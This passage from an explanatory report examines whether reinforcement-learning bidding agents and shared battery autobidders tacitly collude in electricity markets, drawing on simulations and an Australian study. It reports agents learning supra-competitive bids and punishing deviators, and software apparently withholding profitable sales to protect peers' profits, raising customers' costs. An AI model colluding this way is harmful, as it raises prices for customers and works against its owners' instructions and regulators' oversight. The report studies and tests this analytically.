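For the two suppliers in the first section, the deviation gain is 12.5 percent under full collusion and zero at the Nash equilibrium. If the gain is zero for every generator, market power alone can explain the high price. A positive gain means that an agent is passing up immediate profit, perhaps because it is colluding or because it has learned badly. *A Dual-Positive Monotone Parameterization for Multi-Segment Bids and a Validity Assessment Framework* (2026) uses a similar measure to check simulations of a 39-location grid, and treats a small enough gain as a sign that the agents are close to a Nash equilibrium.

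Seredyński and Tsaousoglou selected environments for further tests only if prices were fairly stable and the deviation gain was substantial, and they excluded those where all the agents bid at the upper limit. That left three environments, all with line limits. Two had low demand, one with a medium cost spread and one with a high cost spread, and the third had medium demand and a high cost spread. Since markups rose with demand and fell with the cost spread, the tests probably missed the environments where customers paid the most.

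### Three tests for collusion

The first test extends the forced deviation in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. In every round, not just once, the researchers make one generator choose the most profitable bid against its rivals' latest bids. They count it as a sign of collusion if the rivals punish the deviator with lower bids and later return to their old ones.

With low demand and a high cost spread, all three rivals responded to G1's deviation in this way. With a medium cost spread, G5 and G6 responded strongly but G2 hardly changed its bids, although its costs were the same in both environments. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou suggest that G2 was free-riding. In the high-spread environment, G6 is very cheap but its position on the grid restricts what it can sell, and G5 is expensive, so an effective punishment needs G2's capacity. With a medium spread, G5 and G6 can punish the deviator effectively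 without G2. In the third environment, the rivals did not respond comparably and the deviator kept its gain. However, the deviator there was G5, the most expensive generator, and the rivals might have reacted differently to G1.

In the second test, the researchers train the agents again with very little memory and a very low discount factor. This should make collusion much harder to learn, so bids should fall. The researchers then repeat the forced deviation to see whether the rivals still respond.

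In the third test, the generators abandon their learned strategies and take turns choosing the best bid against the others' current bids. If they had been colluding, the first generators to switch should gain at first, then earn less than before as the others start competing too. This pattern was clearest with low demand and a medium cost spread, where every generator ended up worse off. With a high cost spread, profits also fell below their earlier levels in most cases. The medium-demand environment did not show the pattern.

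| Environment | Forced deviation | Little memory or foresight | Repeated best responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low demand, medium cost spread | Two of three rivals punish | No general fall in bids, punishment disappears | Profits rise, then fall below the learned level |
| Low demand, high cost spread | All three rivals punish | No general fall in bids, punishment disappears | Profits rise, then mostly fall below the learned level |
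| Medium demand, high cost spread | No clear punishment | Bids barely change, still no punishment | No such pattern |

Seredyński and Tsaousoglou conclude that the results in the two low-demand environments are consistent with tacit collusion, but that market power more plausibly explains the results in the third.

The third test can be run without first finding every Nash equilibrium. But it follows only one sequence of best responses, which may lead to an equilibrium that pays unusually badly, or to none at all. In Esmaeili Aliabadi's three-generator example, the two generators that earned most of the profit made 50 percent more in the better equilibria. Starting from a different generator could conceivably change the test's result. The test also can't show why the agents had passed up the initial gain. They may have learned that deviating would cost them later, or they may never have found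 the better bid.

### High bids without punishment

The second test is the hardest to reconcile with collusion. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou had expected agents with little memory or foresight to produce lower prices and profits, but some bids rose, others fell, and there was no general move towards competition. They still count the result as supporting collusion in the two low-demand environments, because G1's rivals stopped punishing it for deviating.

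That is rather weak evidence. An agent that barely remembers earlier rounds can barely respond to a deviation in them, so the punishment would probably have disappeared whether or not it had been keeping bids high. The test does suggest that the punishment depended on memory or foresight, but it doesn't show that the high bids depended on the punishment. Bids stayed high without it, which suggests that they largely did not.

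Seredyński and Tsaousoglou attribute much of the markup to market power. Retraining did not change the line limits, and a generator that customers can't replace profits from a high bid even if it ignores the future. The agents with memory may have added a punishment scheme to bids that would have been high anyway.

Market power may not be the whole explanation. The researchers had selected these environments partly because the original agents could have earned more in a single round by bidding differently. If the retrained agents made similar bids, some of them were probably passing up the same profit, even though they would not have been punished for taking it. This would be naive collusion or incomplete learning. Individual bids did change, though, so the gain from deviating may have changed too. Calculating that gain for the retrained agents would help decide between the explanations,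 because a gain near zero would suggest market power, while a large one would suggest that the agents had failed to find better bids.

Even in the original runs, the apparent punishment might be the generators returning to a resting point, as they would after any disturbance. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suspected this of their pricing agents. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou did not force any generator to raise its bids, which could have tested this explanation. They also did not pair agents from separate training runs, a change that nearly eliminated collusion among the pricing agents. Agents whose critics had joint information might be even more closely adapted to their training partners than the pricing agents were.

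### Would the result carry over to a real grid?

The researchers tested only 3 of the 18 environments, which they chose because they looked suspicious, and found collusion in two. Neither 2 in 3 nor 2 in 18 is therefore a sound estimate of the chance of collusion. The study also reports only one learned outcome for each environment it tested, so it is unclear how often the same environment would lead to the same outcome.

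Demand, costs and line limits were fixed within each environment, so any change in prices came from the agents' bids, and a deviation was relatively easy to detect. On a real grid, agents might mistake a price drop on a windy day for a rival's undercutting. Changing conditions would also alter which lines are full and therefore which generators have market power, so a strategy learned under one pattern of congestion might not work under another.

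Limiting each agent to a single slope could bias the results in either direction. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou argue that the limit makes their finding more convincing, because agents with more freedom could still choose the same collusive bids. But those agents would also have more ways to undercut one another and more options to explore, which could reduce collusion. Pricing agents colluded less when they had more prices to choose from but no extra training.

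The simulated grid is very small, with seven locations and four generators, and every result comes from one learning algorithm. Larger simulations are feasible. *How Satisfactory Can Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods Simulate Electricity Market Dynamics?* (2024) includes a case with 150 power plants, although it was meant to test the simulation method, not to look for collusion. More plants would usually make coordination harder, except where congestion cuts a town off from most of them. Seredyński and Tsaousoglou call their results an "alarm bell" and do not regard them as conclusive.

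## Do learning batteries and charging stations collude?

A gas plant that sells a megawatt-hour now can burn more gas and sell another tonight, but a battery has to recharge first. Selling now therefore costs the battery's owner the price the same energy could fetch later, which economists call the opportunity cost. If the price is $50 per megawatt-hour at noon and the owner expects $80 in the evening, it makes sense to wait. Waiting also helps customers, who get the energy when it is worth more to them.

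An owner whose battery is large enough to move the price has another reason to wait. Suppose the battery holds 10 megawatt-hours, the evening price is $100 minus $5 for each megawatt-hour the owner sells, and any energy left over will sell for $20 per megawatt-hour overnight. Selling all 10 in the evening lowers the price to $50 and earns $500. Selling only 8 keeps the price at $60 and earns $480, plus $40 overnight. The owner gains $20, but evening customers go without 2 megawatt-hours that were worth at least $50 each to them.

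The operator sees a battery keep 2 megawatt-hours while the price is $60. An owner with no effect on prices would do the same if it expected about $60 overnight. *Strategic Arbitrage in Electricity Markets* (Brock, Gadipudi and colleagues, 2026) points out that an operator can check a gas plant's costs against public fuel prices but has no similar benchmark for a battery. Market power and collusion are therefore both harder to prove for storage than for generation.

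### Why two battery owners might take turns

A large battery reduces its own profits when it trades, because buying raises the price and selling lowers it. *Storage games* (Balakin and Roger, 2025) shows that this gives two owners a strong incentive to avoid trading at the same time. In the paper's model, demand is randomly high or low in each round. Two batteries of the same size buy when demand is low and sell when it is high, and each trades either its full capacity or nothing. Generators supply the rest of the electricity.

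Suppose there are four generators and each battery can store 0.2 units without losses. At a price of zero, customers would take 0.5 units in a low-demand round and 1.5 units in a high-demand one.

| Batteries trading | Price in a low round | Price in a high round | Profit per battery from buying and reselling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.30 | – |
| One | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.024 |
| Both | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.008 |

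The owners can avoid trading at the same time by taking turns. When both batteries are empty and demand is low, a coin flip decides which one buys, and the other waits for the next low round. They do the same for selling when both are full. They make fewer trades this way, but each trade earns three times as much. When they take turns, the pair earns an average of 0.008 per round, compared with 0.004 when they compete, and moves a third less energy.

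Battery owners have more reason to cooperate when their batteries are larger. If each battery held 0.25 units, trading at the same time would eliminate the price difference. Balakin and Roger find that direct competition stops being an equilibrium once the batteries are large enough. At intermediate sizes, the owners may take turns buying but sell at the same time. Customers can be better off under this partial cooperation than under competition, if each arrangement is assessed at its most profitable battery size.

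Balakin and Roger acknowledge that the all-or-nothing rule makes cooperation look more attractive than it would be in practice, because a real owner could soften competition by trading less. Owners who never communicate would also need something to replace the coin flip.

### Batteries that learned by trial and error

Abada and Lambin (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, simulated a market in which a few Q-learning agents buy and sell stored electricity. Their earlier summary of the project, *Algorithms in Power Markets*, describes each agent as running a fleet of batteries for many households. The agents learn independently. They know past market prices and their own payoffs, but not how the market works or even that they have competitors. But the model has no random shocks, so past prices still carry information about what rivals did.

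The agents quickly settled on what Abada and Lambin call "seemingly collusive" decisions. Profits were above the competitive level, and customers' surplus and total welfare were lower than they could have been. According to the earlier summary, this happened systematically.

*Deviations from the Nash equilibrium in a two-player optimal execution game* (Lillo and Macrì, 2024), a study of trading algorithms that reviews this work, reports that the battery agents also punished deviations when the researchers disturbed the market after training. Abada and Lambin nevertheless suspected a simpler cause, that the agents had not explored enough to learn that selling more would be profitable. Storage probably makes this mistake more likely. An agent can only discover that selling more in the evening is profitable if it has charged more beforehand, so a single random choice may not be enough. The apparent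 punishment doesn't rule this out, since Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found similar reactions among pricing agents that could still gain by deviating.

The best support for the exploration theory comes from a follow-up study without storage. In *Collusion by mistake*, Abada, Lambin and Tchakarov (2024) had Q-learning agents compete on quantities and varied how much they still explored at the end of training. Agents that still chose randomly 10 percent of the time cooperated less than agents that did so 0.1 percent of the time. Cooperation disappeared with more sophisticated algorithms, including an actor-critic method. This undercuts the claim in the earlier battery summary that results from simple agents are a lower bound on how much algorithms would collude.

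The actor-critic agents consistently outperformed the Q-learning agents, so a company would normally gain by upgrading. Abada and colleagues suggest that if all managers keep using overly simple algorithms, that choice could itself be a sign of tacit collusion.

### Two remedies for the battery market

Abada and Lambin first tried to reduce the collusion by adding a participant that traded to maximize total welfare or to reduce the others' excess profits. To their surprise, this had no significant effect, but two other remedies worked better.

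One proposal was to intervene while the agents are still learning, by having the grid operator or another regulated body trade in the market in a way that teaches them to avoid collusive behavior. This makes sense if poor exploration causes the collusion, because the agents would gain experiences they would otherwise miss, while they are still experimenting. Intervening would be much harder if companies trained their agents in private simulations before connecting them to the market.

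The other remedy was decentralized learning, in which each small battery or generator has its own independent agent instead of sharing one with a fleet. The agents then behaved more competitively. Abada and Lambin call this option more direct but more heavy-handed. The result is less informative about the cause, because splitting up a fleet leaves each agent with less market power, which should make prices more competitive whether or not the fleets had been colluding.

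### Two charging hubs in Tampa

Charging stations sell to drivers rather than to the grid, and they compete on price. *Tacit Algorithmic Collusion in Deep Reinforcement Learning Guided Price Competition* (Paudel and Das, 2024) simulates two identical charging hubs at a road intersection in Tampa, Florida, using local traffic data. Each hub has 150 fast chargers and a large battery. It buys wholesale electricity a day ahead or at short notice, and stores some for later. Every hour, its agent sets a price between the lower of the two wholesale prices and twice that amount. Drivers go to the cheapest hub with a free charger, but treat prices within 5 percent of each other as equal. If only the more expensive hub has a free charger, some drivers leave without charging.

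The researchers compared soft actor-critic, the method Frick used, with a deep Q-network, which replaces the Q-table with a neural network and must choose from a list of prices. They tested the trained agents on 32 days of data held out from training. With two soft actor-critic agents of the basic design, prices averaged 38 percent above the cost of power and the median collusion index was 0.45. Across six combinations of algorithm and network design, the median ranged from 0.18 to 0.45, though the paper's abstract gives 0.14 as the lower end. Soft actor-critic led to significantly higher prices than the deep Q-network, but the network design made no significant difference to average prices.

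Paudel and Das interpret these values as low to moderate collusion, but their index is zero when price equals cost, whereas the one defined earlier is zero at the Nash equilibrium. On such a scale, the two quantity-setting suppliers in the first section would score 0.89 without any collusion, because their Nash profit is 1/9 and their collusive profit is 1/8.

Price equal to cost isn't a Nash equilibrium for the hubs either. If both set their prices at cost, either could raise its price by almost 5 percent, keep the same drivers and start making a profit. Limited space adds to this market power, because once one hub is full, the other can raise its price. When the researchers assumed that drivers would use any available charger, whatever the price, the index rose to 0.6, an increase that market power would also produce.

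It would also have been hard for the hubs to punish each other. Each agent observes the number of drivers looking for a charger, the wholesale prices, and the state of its own battery and power purchases, but not the price its rival set in the previous hour. The energy left in its own battery is at most weak evidence of that price. Without a forced-deviation test or an estimate of the Nash profit, the index can't distinguish naive collusion from ordinary market power.

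The comparison of algorithms also casts some doubt on the idea that poor exploration causes high prices. Paudel and Das think soft actor-critic led to higher prices partly because it explores better. That could be true if the hubs' market power makes high prices profitable even without collusion, since a better learner would then be more likely to find them.

### Batteries in a local electricity market

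Eschenbaum and Greber (2026), in *Market Power and Platform Design in Decentralized Electricity Trading*, measured market power more directly. They simulated six participants who trade electricity with their neighbors through a platform. Three have batteries and the other three don't. The platform buys any shortfall from the outside grid at 30 cents per kilowatt-hour and sells any surplus to it at 5 cents. Local prices lie between these limits. In the main version, if r is local supply divided by local demand, and r is no more than 1, sellers receive

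price = 0.015 / (0.25r + 0.05) dollars per kilowatt-hour.

Sellers therefore get 30 cents when they supply almost nothing, 15 cents when they cover a fifth of demand and 5 cents when they cover all of it. Suppose the only seller is a battery owner, and energy left at the end of the day is worth 5 cents. If the owner ignored its effect on the price, it would sell until it covered all local demand and the price fell to 5 cents. If it took that effect into account, it would stop at 29 percent of demand, where the price is about 12 cents.

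The researchers trained the battery owners' agents either as price-takers, which treated prices as fixed, or as strategic agents, whose training accounted for how their own trades would change prices. They also trained a central planner to minimize the community's total payments to the outside grid. Those payments were $5.67 a day under the planner, $5.71 with price-taking agents and $6.07 with strategic agents. Strategic behavior raised the cost by 6.3 percent compared with price-taking, but this figure is approximate because a separate training run gave 9.3 percent.

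To check whether this was a Nash equilibrium, Eschenbaum and Greber retrained one agent at a time while keeping the others fixed. No agent reduced its costs by more than one cent a day. This low regret suggests that the agents were using market power, with little sign that they were giving up profit to sustain collusion. The equilibrium is only approximate, however, because a cent is not negligible compared with the 0.5 to 3.2 cents a day that battery owners gained from behaving strategically in the comparison of pricing rules.

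Ownership mattered a great deal. In a smaller community, the researchers divided 10 kilowatt-hours of storage equally among one, two or three owners.

| Battery owners | Daily grid cost, strategic | Daily grid cost, price-taking | Difference | Sales withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $2.77 | $2.02 | 37% | 71% |
| Two | $2.45 | $2.10 | 17% | 34% |
| Three | $2.30 | $2.28 | 0.9% | About zero |

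The single owner earned 8 cents more a day by withholding energy. The other participants paid about 82 cents more a day, mostly to buy extra energy from the outside grid.

Having three owners removed nearly all of the measured difference between the strategic and price-taking costs. However, about a third of the narrowing came from a rise in the price-taking cost, from $2.02 to $2.28. This rise may reflect imperfect training, since total storage capacity stayed the same and the number of owners shouldn't matter if they all ignore their effect on prices. The fall in the strategic cost from $2.77 to $2.30 is better evidence that competition helped.

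The pricing rule also had a large effect. When the platform used a fixed mid-market price of 17.5 cents for whichever side was in short supply, the cost of strategic behavior nearly disappeared. The incentive to buy energy purely to resell it nearly disappeared too, so the participant with only a battery had little reason to trade.

In these tests, the agents could not see past market prices. When the researchers showed them these prices, the cost of strategic behavior rose from 9.3 to 19.7 percent. The added information could help agents coordinate, but it could equally help each one judge its own effect on the price. The cause of the increase is unclear, because results varied widely between training runs and the share of sales withheld fell slightly.

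### Does the same happen on a larger grid?

Brock and colleagues found a similar pattern with 48 identical batteries on a standard test grid. Together, the batteries could deliver 2.4 gigawatts for three hours. The researchers split them equally among one to 48 owners and trained the owners' agents for each case. A single owner charged and discharged more slowly than a planner minimizing fuel costs would have. This preserved larger price swings and earned the owner more, but the grid used more fuel. With more owners, storage revenue and fuel savings both moved towards the planner's levels.

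The results for large owners look like Nash equilibria, while the checks for small owners were inconclusive. Brock and colleagues also left out line limits, which could give a battery behind a congested line much more market power than its share of the fleet suggests. Research from Columbia Business School, using data from Los Angeles and Houston, likewise found that competition brings batteries' behavior closer to what a central planner would choose.

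### Why some agents collude and others don't

How the agents learn may explain much of the difference. In the simulation by Brock and colleagues, all the owners start with the same strategy and remain identical throughout training. The same kind of lockstep kept the bandits of Douglas and colleagues from discovering the gain from undercutting. But Brock's training method calculates how an owner's revenue would change if that owner alone changed its strategy, so it can find this gain even though no owner ever undercuts the others. Eschenbaum and Greber's method does much the same.

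An agent in Brock's model sees general market conditions and the charge in its own batteries, but not its rivals' past behavior, so it can't punish them for selling more. Agents in the main version of Eschenbaum and Greber's model can't do so either. Both studies therefore measure the harm that market power can do without a reward-punishment scheme. They don't show that batteries would compete if their agents could observe and remember more. Eschenbaum and Greber leave open whether patient owners who compete with each other indefinitely could withhold even more through tacit coordination.

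Since the studies also differ in their markets and benchmarks, comparing them can't show which factor matters most. A useful experiment would run Abada and Lambin's Q-learning agents in the local electricity market and compare them with the existing agents, keeping the batteries, owners and information the same. If the Q-learning agents withheld more energy and had much higher regret, market power alone could not explain their behavior. Testing the Q-learning agents with and without memory would then help show whether they were deterring one another or had failed to find a better strategy.

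## Has collusion through bidding software been found in a real electricity market?

The agents in the battery and power-plant studies all bid in simulations. In Australia's National Electricity Market, software already bids for real batteries, and the operator publishes the bids. A 2026 study used these bids to investigate whether batteries with different owners but the same software supplier bid as if one company owned them. The researchers concluded that many of them did, and that this cost customers about $5.5 million a year (all amounts are in Australian dollars).

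The suspected route to collusion here is a shared supplier, unlike in the simulations, where separate agents learned to keep prices high.

### How software bids for a battery

A battery has ten price bands for selling power, as generating companies do, and another ten for buying it. The owner must fix the price of each band by 12:30 p.m. the day before, and must give a reason whenever it later moves capacity between bands. To sell, the owner puts capacity in a band at or below the price it expects. To save energy for later, the owner "parks" capacity in a high band, which the operator will probably not need.

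An autobidder is software that builds and submits these bids automatically. It monitors the battery's charge, forecasts prices and plans when to buy and sell, within limits the owner sets on things like risk and battery wear. According to WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, every large battery in the market uses a bidding platform, because an owner without one would need a large team of traders to keep up. Some big energy companies run their own systems. Others buy from specialists, and Modo Energy publishes a directory of suppliers for this market.

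### Which batteries share a supplier?

The study covers 52 batteries from April 2025 to February 2026, with about 4.1 million five-minute observations. The operator doesn't record which software each battery uses, so the researchers inferred it from company filings, product pages and owners' public statements. They matched 42 batteries to 11 providers. Tesla's Autobidder ran 14 of them and Fluence's Mosaic ran 10. Together, these 24 batteries made up about two thirds of the matched capacity. Tesla had 59 percent of matched capacity in Queensland and 57 percent in Victoria, while Fluence had 63 percent in New South Wales.

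Some of the matches are educated guesses. For half of Tesla's 14 batteries, the evidence is indirect, typically that Tesla made the battery and usually supplies the software with it. Wrong matches would tend to hide an effect of shared software. But batteries of the same make may have similar warranties and technical limits, which could make them behave alike whatever software they use. The researchers also couldn't tell whether an owner had changed software supplier during the study.

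### Bids that move together

On July 1, 2025, the operator began publishing more information about stored energy, including how full each region's batteries had been the day before. Until then, companies had to estimate this from their rivals' past trades. The researchers compared bids before and after the change.

For each pair of batteries, the researchers calculated how closely the average price bands in which the two offered their capacity moved together over a day. They did the same for the timing of changes to the batteries' bids. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two batteries moved together perfectly, and 0 would mean no relationship.

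| Pair of batteries | Price band, before | Price band, after | Timing, before | Timing, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same provider, same region | 0.369 | 0.371 | 0.216 | 0.354 |
| Same provider, different regions | 0.221 | 0.178 | 0.196 | 0.252 |
| Different providers, same region | 0.271 | 0.226 | 0.044 | 0.035 |
| Different providers, different regions | 0.217 | 0.180 | 0.050 | 0.035 |

Batteries with the same provider changed their bids at similar times, and did so more after July 2025. For price bands, the correlation between batteries with the same provider in the same region hardly changed while all the other correlations fell, so these batteries moved together more only relative to other pairs.

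The new information may not explain the whole difference. The "before" period covers only April to June. The battery fleet was also growing fast, and each day's average includes whichever pairs were operating, so newly connected batteries could have affected the result. Bids from the same provider also moved together more in regions where a few providers dominated, but the data cover only four regions, so this could easily have another cause.

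The disclosure also seems to have helped batteries bid more efficiently. The researchers checked a sample of bids for simple changes that would have earned the owner at least $1 more in the energy market. They found such a change in 21.7 percent of cases before July 2025 and 8.8 percent afterwards. In the early evening, bids in the upper bands also responded more to scarcity, rising when the region's batteries were low on charge and falling when they were full. A market designer deciding how much to publish would have to weigh this benefit against the risk of closer coordination.

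### Shared forecasts could explain the pattern

Bids can move together without collusion. Suppose two battery owners use the same software, and it forecasts a shortage at 7 p.m. The software will hold back energy in both batteries until then. Each owner would want this for its own profit, even if it didn't know the other existed.

Customers may still pay more. Suppose mild and hot evenings are equally common. Customers use 8,000 megawatt-hours at $90 each on a mild evening and 10,000 at $110 on a hot one, so the average evening costs them $910,000. If more batteries then follow the same forecast, prices might swing more widely, to $80 on mild evenings and $120 on hot ones. The average price is still $100, but the average evening now costs $920,000, because customers buy more when power is expensive. In the study's theoretical model, concentration among software providers has this effect even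 though every battery bids only for its own owner's benefit.

The correlations therefore can't show whose profits the software serves. To find out, the researchers looked for cases where a battery could have sold at a profit but didn't.

### How the conduct test works

If a battery holds back energy that its owner could have sold at a profit, the owner may have made a mistake, or the software may be protecting someone else's profit. The researchers tested the second explanation in four steps:

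1. **They estimated what the stored energy was worth.** They started at 10 p.m., when any leftover energy was worth the average overnight price, and worked backwards in five-minute steps, comparing the value of selling now with the value of waiting. In the evening, the typical value ranged from $38 per megawatt-hour when the battery and the region's fleet were both well charged to $151 when both were low.
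2. **They moved some withheld capacity to the clearing price.** They took 10, 25 or 50 percent of a battery's relevant capacity from just above the clearing price and offered it at a price the operator would accept.
3. **They re-ran the auction.** They used a copy of the operator's dispatch calculation and left everyone else's bids unchanged. Without any changed bids, the copy reproduced actual prices with a median error of 5 cents.
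4. **They compared the profits.** They calculated how much the battery's owner would have gained across all its batteries in the region, including any change in the value of their stored energy. They did the same for its peers, meaning rival owners' batteries that used the same provider.

If the software had already chosen the best bid for everyone whose profits it counted, no change should improve the total:

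owner's gain + λ × change in peers' profit ≤ 0.

The conduct parameter λ is the weight the software puts on the peers' profit relative to the owner's. At λ = 0, it bids to maximize each owner's profit separately, and at λ = 1, it weights the peers' profit and the owner's equally.

Suppose the price is $140 per megawatt-hour and a battery is selling 60 megawatts while holding back 24. Over five minutes, those amounts come to 5 and 2 megawatt-hours. The stored energy would be worth $100 per megawatt-hour later. If the battery sold the extra 2 megawatt-hours now, the price would drop to $138. The owner would make 2 × $38 = $76 more on the extra energy than by saving it, and lose 5 × $2 = $10 on the energy it was already selling. The net gain would be $66, so an owner concerned only with its own profit should sell.

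Now suppose the peers are selling 40 megawatt-hours in the same five minutes. The lower price would cost them $80. With λ = 1, the total is $66 − $80 = −$14, so it makes sense for the battery to hold back. Holding back is consistent with any λ of at least 66/80, or 0.825. If the peers were selling only 10 megawatt-hours, they would lose $20, and even a λ of 1 couldn't explain why the battery held back.

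The researchers combined thousands of such cases. For each λ between 0 and 1, they squared each gain that the inequality left unexplained and added up the results, then chose the λ with the smallest total. The battery with 40 megawatt-hours of peer sales would add 66² = 4,356 to the total at λ = 0, 26² = 676 at λ = 0.5, and nothing at λ = 0.825 or above.

### What the researchers found

The test covered 12 Tesla and 7 Fluence batteries between 4 p.m. and 10 p.m., at times when at least two owners with the same provider had capacity close to the clearing price. It used 15,882 observations, each of one battery in one five-minute auction. The study had already excluded six days with sustained extreme prices.

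When the provider ran between roughly 30 and 70 percent of the battery capacity offered close to the clearing price, the estimates of λ were mostly 1 and never below 0.74. Below 30 percent, including the peers' profits barely improved the fit. Above 70 percent, there were too few cases with several owners to draw a conclusion.

Some threshold is to be expected, because peers that sell little energy lose little when the price falls, but the change was abrupt. For Tesla, choosing the best λ reduced the unexplained total by 0.5 percent when Tesla's share was between 20 and 30 percent, and by 25 percent when it was between 30 and 40 percent. The researchers see this as a real change in behavior. It is unclear why software would start to protect the peers' profits at that point.

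All the batteries in a region lose revenue when the price drops, so the apparent effect of the peers' losses might reflect a general interest in high prices. To check this, the researchers assembled 500 placebo groups for each provider, matched to the real peers in number and capacity. The groups consisted of rival owners' batteries that used other providers but were also bidding close to the clearing price. No placebo group's losses explained the restraint as well as the real peers' losses did.

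| Provider | Unexplained total explained by real peers | Explained by the average placebo group |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | 19.6% | 13.2% |
| Fluence | 9.7% | 2.1% |

The researchers also considered whether hindsight could explain the effect. They knew how each auction turned out, while the software had to rely on a forecast, so some bids might look too cautious only in retrospect. That problem should be worst for bids submitted long before the auction, but the effect was strongest for bids submitted in the last 15 minutes and vanished for those submitted more than an hour ahead.

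The researchers found nothing comparable when they tested the market for services that keep the grid's frequency stable. This is only weak evidence of competition there, because the changes they tried would have altered the peers' profits by less than $5 in total, compared with $559,000 in the energy market.

### An estimate near one can mislead

The method biases the estimate of λ toward 1, the value that would indicate full collusion. Every change the researchers tested offered more energy at the clearing price, which usually lowered the price and hurt the peers. A higher λ puts more weight on those losses, which tends to reduce the unexplained total whatever the software was doing. When the researchers randomly reassigned the peers' losses among Tesla's cases, the estimate usually stayed at 1. For Fluence, it usually fell well below the original estimate, so Fluence's λ is more informative.

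A further test is whether the software held back more energy whenever the peers would have gained more than the owner lost, as it should have if it maximized joint profit. Evidence that it often didn't would suggest a λ below 1.

The improvement in fit is better evidence than λ itself, but it is modest. In the range where the researchers detected the effect, the best λ explained 14 to 28 percent of the apparent restraint for Tesla and 6.5 to 18 percent for Fluence. The rest must have had other causes or reflected errors in the estimated value of stored energy. The average placebo group also achieved about two thirds of Tesla's improvement, so only about a third of it is clearly tied to Tesla's software, compared with nearly four fifths for Fluence.

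The restraint might come from a cost that the researchers missed, such as battery wear. For Fluence, an extra cost of $8 to $28 per megawatt-hour sold would explain it just as well as the peers' profits do. That doesn't seem outlandish, since the study's allowance for wear appears to be only about $1 for many batteries. For Tesla, the required cost was $16 or $59 in two of the four ranges of market share, and no finite cost was enough in the other two. A uniform cost also wouldn't explain why the real peers fit better than the placebo groups.

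Ordinary market power could also explain the restraint. Renew Economy's *Charge, discharge, dominate* argues that battery owners increasingly use the same tactics as companies with large fossil-fuel fleets. Those companies own or control many of the new batteries, according to Renew Economy's *Regulator outlines fears of AIs and battery trading collusion*. The conduct test includes an owner's other batteries in the region but leaves out its coal and gas plants, which would also earn less at a lower price. The placebo groups partly address this, because if owners only wanted a high price for their other plants, batteries with a different provider should have explained the restraint equally well.

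### How might a shared supplier cause this?

The researchers inferred the software's behavior from its bids without examining any code. A provider may be deliberately maximizing its customers' joint profits, but the same pattern could arise by accident.

Suppose an autobidder uses past data to estimate how much the price falls when its battery sells more. If other batteries with the same software usually sell more at the same time, their sales also lower the price, but the software may attribute the whole drop to its own battery. In the earlier example, the true drop was $2. If the software estimated a drop of $12, it would predict a gain of 2 × $28 = $56 on the extra sale and a loss of 5 × $12 = $60 on existing sales. It would therefore not make the extra sale, which would have raised the owner's earnings by $66.

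This would count as naive collusion, because the software wouldn't need information about its peers or an objective that includes their profits. The mistake resembles that of Douglas and colleagues' identical bandits, which never got data on what undercutting alone would earn. It would also be consistent with the placebo result, because batteries with the same provider move together more than others do. There is no direct evidence that either product makes this mistake. But Fluence's customers can adjust an assumption about how prices respond, according to Fluence's *Submission to the Rebidding and Technical Parameters Guideline Review Consultation Paper* (2026), so that setting would be a sensible place to look.

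The study doesn't show that any autobidder learned to collude by trial and error. Fluence says its product uses machine learning to forecast prices and then optimizes bids within fixed rules. The company considers reinforcement learning, the family of trial-and-error methods that includes Q-learning, impractical for batteries because such methods can't reliably stay within physical limits. If Fluence's account is accurate, the Australian results provide little evidence about how Q-learning agents would behave in a real market.

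It's also uncertain whether the behavior would be tacit collusion in the strict sense, which requires that rivals don't communicate. A provider that used one customer's private data to set another's bids would be passing information between competitors. There would be no communication if each battery's software worked separately and made the same mistake, but the bids could look the same.

### What the software companies say

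Fluence and Tesla rejected the general concern in letters to the Australian Energy Regulator in March 2026, before the study appeared. Neither seems to have responded to the study itself.

Fluence says its system keeps customers' batteries separate, so that one unit is "unaware that Unit B even exists". It also says that no two customers use the software in the same way, and that human traders often override it. Tesla (2026) says its system can't coordinate with others "without explicit human input", although on its product page the company advertises *Autobidder*'s ability to "autonomously monetize" batteries.

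If the batteries are separate in the way Fluence describes, its software can't be adding up customers' profits directly. The software could still accidentally overestimate each battery's effect on the price. Differences in customers' settings are also plausible, since a correlation of 0.37 is low enough to allow for them.

The importance of human traders is harder to judge. The researchers assume that owners rarely change the software's proposed bids because the bids are complex, but they don't report how often owners do change them. Fluence's evidence of human control is that many batteries changed their bids less often than usual during several days of very high prices in June 2025. The researchers excluded four days in that month because of extreme prices, so Fluence's example may have little bearing on the ordinary evenings in the study.

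Tesla has offered to show regulators how its software works. A controlled test would probably settle more questions than another year of market data. Tesla could run the software twice for one battery, changing only the information about another customer's battery. If the bids changed, the batteries' bids would not be independent. If they stayed the same, investigators could check how the software estimates its effect on prices, and whether it confuses one battery's effect with a whole group's.

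Competition between software companies could also limit the problem. WattClarity notes that barriers to entry are relatively low and that newer suppliers are already competing with Tesla and Fluence. An owner whose software passes up profitable sales has a reason to switch, and would still benefit afterward if batteries using the old software continued to hold back sales. However, the loss may be too small for owners to notice. The researchers examined sampled cases where taking peers' profits into account would reverse the decision to sell. Over 305 days, owners gave up about $28,600 in these cases, while their peers kept about $54,200 that they would otherwise have lost.

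### Is $5.5 million a year a lot?

The cost to customers is much larger than the transfers between batteries because one price applies to everyone in a region. For each case in the relevant range, the researchers found the change in bids that would have helped the owner most. They multiplied the resulting price drop by the region's demand, counting each region only once per auction, and scaled the result up from their sample to the full year. The median price drop was $1.28 per megawatt-hour and the average was $2.70. Tesla's batteries accounted for $3.1 million of the annual total and Fluence's for $2.4 million.

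The $5.5 million estimate is best read as a rough indication of scale. The researchers consider it conservative because they changed only one battery's bid at a time. If all the batteries with the same provider had sold more, the price would have dropped further. But the estimate could also be too high, because it includes the full price effect of each missed sale, even when the battery held back for another reason. It also leaves out later effects. A battery that sells more at 6 p.m. has less to sell at 8 p.m., so customers might have paid more later that evening. Rival batteries might also have responded to the lower price by saving their energy.

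Harm of that size is small compared with recent price changes. The Australian Energy Regulator found that average wholesale prices fell in all five regions in 2025, by between $1.48 per megawatt-hour in Tasmania and $32.73 in Queensland. Battery capacity grew from 2.2 to 6.1 gigawatts in the same year. Victoria's price fell by $6.41, which would save about $5.5 million a week in a region using 5,000 megawatts on average.

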